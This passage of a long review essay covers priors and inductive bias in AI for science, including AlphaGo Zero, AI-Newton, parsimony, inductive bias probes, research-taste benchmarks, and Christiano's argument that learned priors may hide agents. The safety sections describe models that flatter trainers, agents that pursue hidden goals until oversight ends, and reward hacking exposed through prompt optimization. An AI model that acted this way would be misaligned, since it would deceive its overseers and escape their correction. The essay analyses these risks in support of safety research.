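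Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, developed this into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want AI agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and to observe and act on their surroundings directly. An agent's rewards should come from the effects of its actions rather than from people judging those actions in advance, and it should be free to reason in ways people do not. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now training systems by reinforcement learning with no human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a hypothetical machine that could derive the laws of physics from first principles.

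The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents the 2025 paper as building on the bitter lesson, but their targets differ. The bitter lesson essay is mainly about knowledge that researchers put in by hand. A large language model uses a great deal of computation to learn human knowledge from a large body of text, so the essay gives little reason to object to the prior it learns. The 2025 paper also argues for moving beyond the human data.

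### AlphaGo Zero and the perfect score

The most impressive evidence for learning from experience comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to that version that had also started from human games.

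The new program also had a better network design, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

AlphaGo Zero still had built-in knowledge of the rules, the layout of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. The rules also provided a reward that was always correct, since they determine who has won every finished game. Science has no equivalent reward. Accurate prediction can serve as one, but f₁ and f₂ would receive the same reward on every case observed so far. A learner can only tell them apart after someone tests a case where their predictions differ. Mathematics is more like Go, because a program can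 check a formal proof.

AlphaGo Zero also played its games very quickly, at about 19 a second over those three days. A laboratory that did one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to match its 4.9 million games. Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper, and experiments do not become cheaper at the same rate. More processors do not give cosmologists more supernovae to observe. Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, and where data are scarce the short term may last a very long time. The record of science summarizes centuries of experiments, some of which a learner without it would have to repeat.

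### What AI-Newton starts with

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could build the concepts of mechanics from data. The program worked from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, with random errors added to the measurements. In each trial, it selects an experiment and a few concepts, then looks for combinations of them that stay constant or always equal zero. If the same relation holds in other experiments, the program proposes it as a general law.

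The program defined mass, for example, by hanging each ball from the same spring and recording how far the spring stretched. In collisions between balls, it found that the quantity physicists call kinetic energy was conserved. That quantity was not conserved when springs were involved, so the program looked for a simple extra term that would restore the law, and found elastic potential energy. Similar steps for gravity led it to the general law of conservation of energy. With a limit of 1,200 trials, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law. It could also define mass by how quickly a ball oscillates on a spring, and it found that the two definitions give the same number. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass.

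Fang and colleagues describe the program as having no prior physical knowledge. It has no list of successful equations, but it starts with quite a lot of other knowledge.

| Built in | Content |
|---|---|
| Objects | Balls, springs and other types of object, already distinguished |
| Measurements | Positions in three dimensions, distances, spring lengths and clock time |
| Geometry | How the objects are connected, and the shape of any constraint such as a slope |
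| Operations | Arithmetic, whole-number powers, derivatives and gradients |
| Types of concept | A quantity for each object or group of objects, a sum over objects, a fixed property of an object, or a universal constant |
| Types of law | A quantity stays constant, or an expression equals zero |
| Preferences | Quick analyses first, simple repairs to failed laws, and no equation that follows from simpler ones |

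AI-Newton's starting assumptions are much like the top level of a hierarchical Bayesian model. Its designers did not give it the concept of energy, but they let it form sums over objects and look for quantities that stay constant, which is the form the conservation laws of mechanics take. The data came from a simulator that solved the equations of Newtonian mechanics, so a compact set of laws was certain to exist. Sutton's essay advises against building in space and objects, and AI-Newton starts with both.

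Fang and colleagues show that a program can recover a science's main concepts without knowing which equations succeeded. They also report that removing some experiments at random changed how long the important discoveries took but did not prevent them. The case for learning from experience would be much stronger if a program with fewer built-in ideas found a new law from real measurements, and weaker if such programs, given as many real experiments as scientists had, kept failing until someone supplied human concepts.

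### When simplicity misleads

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had defeated simpler methods. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, argues from successes like this that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, make a more careful case, distinguishing between having few components, such as causes or variables, and being inflexible, which means fitting few possible results. A model can have one of these properties without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

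A simple model can go wrong by leaving out something important. In one example, the relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age printed on the box can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Simple models of brain activity can also show oscillations where there is only slow change across space and time.

Such errors can also affect which experiments scientists do next. In an earlier computer simulation, Dubova and colleagues gave artificial scientists models that could not fully describe their world. Those that chose experiments at random ended up with better models than those that chose experiments to test or distinguish their theories. An AI that inherits the wrong prior could similarly go wrong, both when it interprets data and when it decides what data to collect.

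Dubova and colleagues also report that extra parameters don't always make predictions worse. When researchers fitted polynomials to data from a cubic curve, the cubic predicted well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly, and one of degree 1,000 predicted well. This is a bigger problem for counting parameters as a measure of simplicity than for simplicity in general. The fitting method appears to favour smooth curves even in the largest model, much as Mingard's networks favour simple functions despite having many weights. Goldblum and colleagues add a preference for simplicity deliberately, by penalizing high powers of x more heavily, and find that a single high-degree polynomial then works for both small and large data sets.

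The best time to apply the preference may be late in an investigation. Dubova and colleagues describe methods that train a complex model first and then compress it into a simpler one that is just as accurate. Fitting the simple model directly to the data often works less well. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that a gradual penalty on rule-breaking equations worked better than an immediate ban.

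*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion of simple solutions to problems that people have failed to solve. If a trivial answer existed, someone would probably have found it, so a simple model that seems to work may be exploiting a superficial feature of the data that will be absent elsewhere. This argument matters for scientific discovery because people want AI to work on such problems. It is weaker where nobody has searched thoroughly, or where the answer can be stated briefly only in terms that nobody has tried.

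Simple models still do well in many settings. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex ones are better at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. *Global cycling of dissolved organic carbon between seawater and sediments* reports that the predictions of two types of neural network got worse as the number of parameters rose. It is unclear how well models with far more parameters than data points work in completely new settings. If simpler models, chosen beforehand, predicted better in such settings in most fields, the case against parsimony would be much weaker. A complex model that kept its advantage in new settings, and that nobody could compress without losing accuracy, would be evidence against parsimony.

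Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) summarizes a paper by Dubova and colleagues as showing that scientists make mistakes by relying too much on parsimony, but the paper concludes that simplicity and complexity are complementary, and that which is more useful depends on the scientists' goals, the context and the stage of the research. Dubova and colleagues say that assuming an untested drug has no effect is sensible if most drugs turn out to have none, but that assuming aspirin has no side effects is less sensible, because doctors already know that it affects the body. A measure based only on the hypotheses' form would rank "no effect" first in both cases. Researchers have to consult the record of earlier drugs to know when that ranking is justified, as van Zwet and colleagues did with clinical trials.

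## The safety case for giving AI human priors

The choice of prior affects how accurate a learner is. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that it also affects safety. He wanted AI systems to start from a prior that people would endorse, and proposed a way to train them to do so.

### Christiano's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who fits a neural network to data is using a prior that nobody believes. The network may settle on the function with the smallest weights, or on whichever one the training algorithm reaches first. A thoughtful person who had learned from the same data would have different beliefs. The network therefore needs more data than it should, and it generalizes in ways that people would reject.
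2. This prior is broad enough to include programs that contain better priors of their own. Once there are enough data, one of those programs may be the most probable explanation.
3. The simplest programs with good priors may be agents, meaning systems that reason and pursue goals.
4. Training tests such an agent only on the training data. In other situations its behaviour depends on its own prior and goals, which nobody chose.

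### Direct and indirect models

The second step is easiest to see with a universal prior. A prior P is universal if, for every prior Q that a computer could calculate, there is a constant c greater than zero such that P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every string of data x. Solomonoff's prior is the standard example. The total loss of a universal prior never exceeds that of any given Q by more than a fixed amount.

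No program can use a universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam: for any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to predict by always choosing a next symbol to which it assigns a probability of at most 50 per cent. A neural network's prior is broad but not universal, so this part of the argument applies to real networks only by analogy.

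A universal prior can represent the same facts directly, with a program that describes how the world works, or indirectly, with a program that first sets up another prior, which then describes the world. Christiano's example is a clumsy programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times. Suppose the best account of some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language. The direct model then takes 10,000 characters in the clumsy one. But an interpreter for the ordinary language might take 300 characters, or 3,000 with the repetitions, and it could then read the 1,000-character account without repetitions. The indirect model takes only 4,000 characters in total, so it is far more probable under the universal prior. With this interpreter, the indirect model is shorter for any account of more than about 333 characters.

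An interpreter is harmless, but Christiano expects the best priors to belong to reasoners. Even a reasoner that knew nothing about our universe could work out that a good hypothesis must explain why anyone exists to consider it, which rules out most random programs. Suppose specifying such a reasoner takes a million extra bits, and its better prior saves a tenth of a bit on each observation. After 10 million observations, it has saved as many bits as it added. After 20 million, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the model without a reasoner.

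### What a learned agent might do

One of Christiano's two main worries about such an agent concerned questions whose answers people can't check. If trainers reward a system for answers that look right to them, an honest policy and a policy of telling them what they want to hear earn the same reward on every question they can check, just as f₁ and f₂ fit the same three observations. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of Christiano's idea, explains that the second policy may be simpler because it deals only with what the trainers can verify, whereas the honest policy must also keep track of things they can't. Researchers now call the problem of getting honest answers in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge", and Friedl and colleagues (2026) have formally defined it using causal diagrams.

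The other worry is that the agent may have an unrelated goal and predict well only because doing so helps it reach that goal. It could then behave very differently once nobody can check its predictions or change it.

The third step is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on whether specifying an agent takes fewer bits than the agent's prior saves, and nobody can calculate either number. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) examines the version about Solomonoff's prior, in which a civilization in some simple universe simulates other worlds in order to influence whoever makes predictions in them. Wyeth had been sceptical but came to accept part of the argument. Solomonoff's prior gives no special weight to universes that contain a predictor, although we know that ours does, and this omission could favour such strange hypotheses. But the civilization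 would need simple physical laws, life that evolves fairly quickly, a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. The hypothesis also loses probability whenever an expected intervention doesn't happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably safe in practice.

That doesn't refute the argument as it applies to real systems. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument barely depends on Solomonoff's prior and that a more general one can replace it. The guarantee about total loss isn't very reassuring either, because a limit of 1,000 bits allows about a hundred mistakes made with 99.9 per cent confidence, and an agent could make all of them at the moments that matter most.

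### Learning the prior

Christiano's remedy, in *Learning the prior* (2020), is to give the system a better prior from the start, so that training is less likely to find another. He considers a large set D of questions with known answers, and a set D* of new questions of a somewhat different kind. For example, D might hold forecasts from the last few years and D* questions about the next few. The usual method is to fit a network to D and run it on D*, so the network's own prior determines how the old answers are extended to the new questions. A person who had studied all of D could make that judgement instead, but D may contain billions of examples.

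The proposal gets round this with a text Z, which might be a few pages of background claims, rules of thumb and estimates. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a simplified version of the procedure.

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for Z are, and a model learns to predict their judgements. This gives Prior(Z).
2. People look at one question at a time, assume that Z is true, and judge how likely each answer is. A second model learns to predict these judgements, which gives P(y | x, Z).
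3. A search looks for the Z with the highest value of

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

   where the sum covers every question and answer in D. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge some of those too, and both models train on the new judgements.
4. People use the winning text, Z*, to answer a random sample of questions from D*. A network learns from their answers and handles the remaining questions.

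The score in the third step is Bayes' rule in logarithms, leaving out a constant that is the same for every Z. People never have to take in all of D, because once they accept Z they can judge each case separately.

Networks still make predictions in this scheme, but Christiano argues that this doesn't just move the bad prior somewhere else, because each network works on the kind of cases it learned from. In the fourth step, for instance, people answer a random sample of D*, and the network answers the rest. People make the riskier step from D to D*. The second model also gains nothing by secretly storing facts about D, since it is rewarded for matching people's judgements and not for getting the answers right.

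### Two descriptions of a husky

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people who label them don't know the names of the breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some of those in D* are on grass. One candidate for Z is the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if the lower half has many white pixels.

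Suppose D has 100 photographs and people find the snow rule slightly easier to apply. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, Prior(Z) | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Log of plausibility | −3.91 | −10.82 |
| Probability given to each correct label | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sum of log probabilities for 100 photographs | −5.13 | −3.05 |
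| Total score | −9.04 | −13.87 |

The search picks the description of a husky as a wolf-like dog, although the snow rule fits the photographs better. People who read that description will recognize a husky on grass, but a network fitted directly to D might well miss it.

This works only while the prior outweighs the difference in fit. Each photograph like these adds about 0.02 to the snow rule's advantage in fit, so with more than 331 of them the snow rule would score higher overall. More photographs would help only if some showed huskies off the snow, or if the search found a better text. Such a text could describe the wolf-like dog and add that the huskies in D all happened to be photographed on snow. It would fit as well as the snow rule, and people would know not to rely on snow elsewhere.

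### Considered judgement and the record of success

Prior(Z) measures how plausible people find a claim when they think about it, whereas a record-based prior measures how often similar claims have succeeded. The two agree if the people judging the claim know the record and defer to it, but people often don't.

Suppose that 100 earlier drugs each came with a convincing explanation of how they would work, and 10 of them worked. A prior based on that record gives the next such drug a 10 per cent chance, while a judge impressed by the explanation might give it 40 per cent. A judge can also score a theory lower than its record warrants, as one with Planck's distaste for discontinuity would have done with quantum theory. Where no record exists, we have only judgement. Nobody has catalogued the successful and failed theories about huskies, but anyone can see that a dog's breed doesn't depend on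 what it is standing on.

The two priors also have different purposes. The main reason to use the record is accuracy. Christiano wants accuracy too, but he also wants the system to extend its knowledge in ways that people would accept. These aims conflict wherever people's judgement predicts worse than the record, and developers will then be tempted to use the record or an ordinary network instead of people's judgement. Putting the record into Z could reduce the conflict. If Z included the figures on earlier drugs, people could take them into account and still decide whether the new drug was a special case.

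### The cost, and a recent test

Christiano admits that finding Z* may be much harder than training an ordinary network. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that each reduce the error, but a text can't be adjusted this way. He suggests having people propose or alter candidates and then training a model to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They improved a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. A stronger model read samples of its answers and rewards, then revised the instructions to raise the reward, so the instructions played much the same role as Z. Each of the three reward schemes had a deliberate flaw. In one, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the model was rewarded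 for agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and for giving sensible answers to everyone else.

When the rewritten instructions led the model to exploit a flaw often, the instructions usually described the exploit in plain language. The exploit appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned to exploit the same flaws through ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then told another language model what the exploit was and had it delete the lines describing it from the instructions. Exploitation fell, and the answers improved by the standard the researchers really cared about.

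Searching over text also took less computation than Christiano had feared, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. The researchers tested only one model in this role and only exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning.

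The experiment tested whether a search can find useful knowledge in readable form, but it had no counterpart to Prior(Z). The search kept whatever earned the most reward, and in most runs it was explicitly asked to find exploits. Deleting bad lines afterwards did roughly the job that human judgement would do during the search. In rare cases, instructions produced an exploit indirectly, so readable text may still have effects that people don't expect.

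### Going beyond what people can read

A Z of a few pages limits the system to roughly human-level answers. Christiano notes that the system wouldn't even match a person who had spent years practising on D. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to identify dogs from a text that explains how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Such a text would have to be enormously long.

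Christiano proposed letting Z grow to the size of a library and having AI help people use it. In debate, two models argue about what Z implies for a question, citing short passages, and a person decides who is right. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for copies of a model to answer, and the model then learns to imitate the combined result. Either method might let people use a Z too long for them to read in full.

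People would find it much harder to judge whether a whole library is plausible than to look up what it implies for one case. If Z makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. A single contradiction reduces that chance to zero. Real claims aren't independent, so people would also have to know how they are related. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers whether people could work this out by looking at a few claims at a time.

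A roll of a four-sided die shows why this can fail. Consider the claims "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Each has a probability of one half. Any two are both true only when the die lands on 1, which makes all three true, so each pair and the full set have a probability of one quarter. Now replace the last claim with "the result is 2 or 3". Each claim and each pair has the same probability as before, but the three can never all be true. Someone who checked only single claims and pairs couldn't tell the two sets apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who raised the problem of judging a large Z, hopes to learn when such shortcuts fail and to leave a margin for error.

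Barnes suggests another form for Z, a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as a dog's ears. People could then use the network's ability to recognize things in images without having to describe that ability in words. The notes might be false, and labeling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the photographs in D equally well. But a person who saw that the "husky detector" responded only to snow, and not to ears or fur, would find the label implausible. About a year after the original proposal, Christiano also came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network trained on D. The method then becomes hard to separate from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned. It would work only if people could understand the network well enough to judge it, which was much of the difficulty in the original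 problem.

### Rare failures and different goals

Even if people could judge any Z, checking a random sample of answers guarantees good behaviour only on average, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Christiano's proposal. If a system gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none in N training answers, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in the 10N answers after training. Christiano agreed, and thinks such failures need a separate remedy, such as deliberately searching for inputs that cause them. His method is meant to help with that search by letting people tell which answers are bad.

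A system that predicts as people do may still have different goals, just as a skilled fraudster shares most of the victim's beliefs about the world. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that the method rewards a system for generalizing as people would but can't ensure that it does. A system seeking power might give the answers people would give as long as that helped it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees, and adds that new cases always differ from those used in training, at least in their date. A system could use such a difference to tell when people can no longer correct it.

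Shah also thinks a solution to this problem might deal with unsafe priors as a side effect, in which case nobody would need to build in human ones. But a readable Z would still help people check a system's beliefs, even if it revealed nothing about the system's goals.

Christiano's first step is also worth reconsidering now that developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing before giving them a specific task. Such a model probably already expects a breed name to refer to the dog, not the snow, because people write about dogs that way. The more human judgement a model absorbs from this writing, the less a separate procedure for learning the human prior would add.

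## Whether training on human text passes on the preferences of science

Training on human text could give a language model three things: the content of theories, such as the formula for gravitation; knowledge of what scientists say they prefer, such as simple theories over complicated ones; and a tendency to favour the same hypotheses as scientists when new data leave the choice open. Only the third is an inductive bias, and a model could learn the other two without it. Language models can recite many of Feynman's equations, but this doesn't show that they have the bias, since a student can memorize a textbook and still expect the wrong kind of law in the laboratory.

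### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inductive bias probe, which measures the tendency separately from the knowledge. The probe tests whether a network generalizes according to a particular "world model", meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them.

In their simplest example, a piece moves along a line of five positions, starting from the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so they belong to the same state. A network first learns to predict the next move in many such sequences. The researchers then give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences, and see how it labels new ones. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they calculate two scores:

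- *respecting state*, which is higher the more often two sequences in the same state get the same label;
- *distinguishing state*, which is higher the more often two sequences in different states get different labels.

Both scores are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none. The labels are random, so there is no correct answer the network could have memorized, and the scores depend only on which cases it treats as alike.

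All the trained networks predicted legal moves every time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the five positions and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct an Othello board from the list of moves, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the same legal next moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept only as much of the position as it needed to predict the next move. If language models work similarly, training on scientific papers should pass on whatever preferences help predict the next word of a paper, which may not include all the preferences that produced the research.

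The probe can also fail to detect useful learning. The transformer trained on Othello games judged which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained network given the same examples. But its probe scores were no better than the untrained network's, and one was clearly worse.

### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of planetary positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet would stay where it was. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they used the probe to check whether the network treated systems with similar states alike. They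 compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true states. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using simulated systems with known forces. Then they ran a symbolic regression program on its predictions for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies. The correct law is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

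| Sample | Force law implied by the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The details probably mean little, since we would expect nested sines from an equation search that is fitting noise. The important result is that no compact law summarized the network's predictions, although the data contained enough information to find one. When a crude method was given the true states and averaged the forces from the two most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

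This network was not trained on any physics text. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the hope that a system will learn scientific theories from raw experience than against the idea that human text passes on scientists' preferences.

### Whether the experiment was too narrow

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own, initially random code. Nothing in the design indicated that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly succeeded. A circular orbit, translated into the network's codes, came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't measure distances reliably can hardly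 discover a law about them. In a simplified test, their fitted formula implies that using ten times as many intervals requires about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

They therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not compound. A network given a long stretch of past positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the two most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory.

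This makes it hard to treat the original failure as a general limit on neural networks. But the task was easier, because every planet orbited a sun of the same fixed strength, so the network never had to work out the role of mass. Liu and colleagues also imposed the decisive preference, for laws in which the next state depends only on the immediate past, because they knew that mechanics works that way. An earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation, which Vafa and colleagues cite, had Newton's laws of motion built in. In both cases people supplied some of what science had already learned, though Liu and colleagues supplied much less of it.

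Another objection is that the test, which retrains the network, damages what it is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the solar-system experiment with a probe that leaves the original network unchanged. For Jupiter, the retrained network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true values, so they tended to fall when they should have risen. The probe's predictions had a correlation above 0.85. The probe did worse on Venus, where the correlation was about 0.4, and its predictions for Uranus were off by about 70 per cent on average. The paper concludes that the correct physics was present in the original network and that retraining destroyed it.

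That may be true, but Vafa and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence. Researchers can often extract many different quantities from a network's internal activity, and finding one there doesn't show that the network uses it to generalize. If a network contains information about forces but loses it after a little retraining, it has the content of the theory in some sense but lacks a robust preference for that theory on new tasks.

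### Language models on the same problem

Vafa and colleagues also gave the force problem to three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contained plenty of physics. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces, and asked the model to predict the rest. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but most of their predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on their predictions also produced incorrect formulas, though simpler ones than it had for the orbit network.

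This is the most direct test of whether a model that knows a law also generalizes by it, but the test is weak. In the sample prompt, the planet's distance from its sun falls from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's. Newton's law implies that the force rises by about 11 per cent, while a force that depended on 1/r instead of 1/r² would rise by about 5 per cent. The ten known values are scattered along this smooth path, so someone who had never heard of gravity could do well by drawing a curve through them. The poor answers may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of producing hundreds of numbers as to a failure to use the law of gravitation. The experiment also covered only five solar systems, and today's models are far more capable.

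### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

Some experiments test which of two rules a language model follows when its data fit both. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) did this with strings of 0s and 1s. The simple rule gives the first digit, and the complex rule gives whichever digit is more common among three other positions, for example the second, fourth and fifth. Both rules give 1 for the string 11010, but for 10000 the simple rule gives 1 and the complex rule gives 0. On new strings, GPT-4 followed the simple rule when all the examples had fitted both rules, and the complex rule when the examples had fitted only that one.

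GPT-4 thus acts on a preference for simplicity, at least in this setting, but this doesn't show that the preference came from human text. Copying one digit is simpler than comparing three on almost any measure, and even the untrained networks studied by Goldblum and colleagues favoured simple strings. Evidence for an inherited preference would have to come from cases where the shortest option is not the one scientists would habitually favour, as with the xˣ formulas for the supernovae.

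People also look for more than brevity in an explanation. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) distinguishes several kinds of simplicity, including the number of causes or parameters in an explanation, and suggests that people may add these kinds together. It also notes that people prefer explanations in which diseases cause symptoms over the reverse. That preference comes from knowledge of the world, not from the form of the explanation, so a model could be perfectly concise and still lack it.

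*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of comparing models with people. It tests whether models produce parsimonious hypotheses to explain a set of observations. Human annotators also choose the best of three hypotheses, but under instructions to pick the most concise one that accounts for the observations. Agreement with their choices would show that a model can apply this rule, but not that its preferences match those people have without a rule.

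### Predicting what scientists will find

Tests that use real research come closer to the judgements scientists make. An early one, BrainBench, pairs abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with altered versions that report different results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that language models picked the real result more often than neuroscientists did, and that extra training on the neuroscience literature further improved their accuracy. The models were also more accurate when they were more confident.

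A model chose whichever version had the lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. In one example, the real abstract had a perplexity of 1.46 and the altered one 2.17, which means the model gave each successive piece of text a typical probability of about 69 per cent in the real abstract and 46 per cent in the altered one. The score is thus a prior over findings, learned from what earlier papers had reported.

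*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) then trained models on scientific text written backwards. These models also excelled at BrainBench, although no scientist learns a field that way. This suggests that the models succeed by learning which methods, brain regions and results go together, not necessarily by following scientists' reasoning. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a prior calibrated to what science has found, but it is much weaker evidence that the models weigh hypotheses as scientists do.

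### Agreeing with researchers about what to try

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share researchers' opinions of work that nobody has done yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

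Two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the ranking of models means little. But if models automatically came to share researchers' judgement as their general ability improved, we would expect these two to have done visibly better.

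Part of the failure comes from how models handle the task. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69 per cent of the 74 pairs with different prompts right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

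A model also can't absorb a consensus that doesn't exist. Before discussion, and with no selection for confident judgments, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 per cent to different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. AI safety is a young field and, according to Bonk, has had too little success for anyone's sense of a promising idea to carry much authority. Neuroscience has a far longer record, which may be one reason the BrainBench results were so much better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks the narrower question of whether a machine-learning proposal is methodologically sound, which avoids some of the disagreement about values. It uses conference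 reviewers' scores for 1,099 proposals as the standard.

Baig and colleagues showed the models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped some models and not others. The models' written justifications often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher had liked before. Like the orbit network, the models seem to have found a shortcut that fitted the examples, which is the more worrying result for anyone hoping to pass on scientific taste by example.

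In its main test, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six language models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with what the same scientific communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them furthest below the human papers on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. The models had evidently learned what these communities work on much better than how they decide what is worth trying. But the low ratings don't show that the unusual ideas were bad, since the experts may share their community's taste.

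Models seem to do much better when results can settle which choice was best. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model outperformed human experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It becomes clear fairly quickly whether an experimental design is good, so a model can learn to recognize good designs by trial and error as well as from text. The value of a question may take years to emerge, and even then it is hard to measure. *TastyBench* found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gathered citations, but it also suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research taste.

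## Whether human-like priors make AI behaviour more predictable and better aligned

Christiano treats shared priors as a route to safety, but sharing them might have three different benefits. People might predict an AI system's behaviour better, the system might be more accurate on new kinds of cases, or it might pursue what people want. None of these guarantees the others. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than its counterpart trained on human games, but beat it at Go. A gamekeeper may know exactly where a poacher will go next, although the two want opposite things.

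### Seeing similarities as people do

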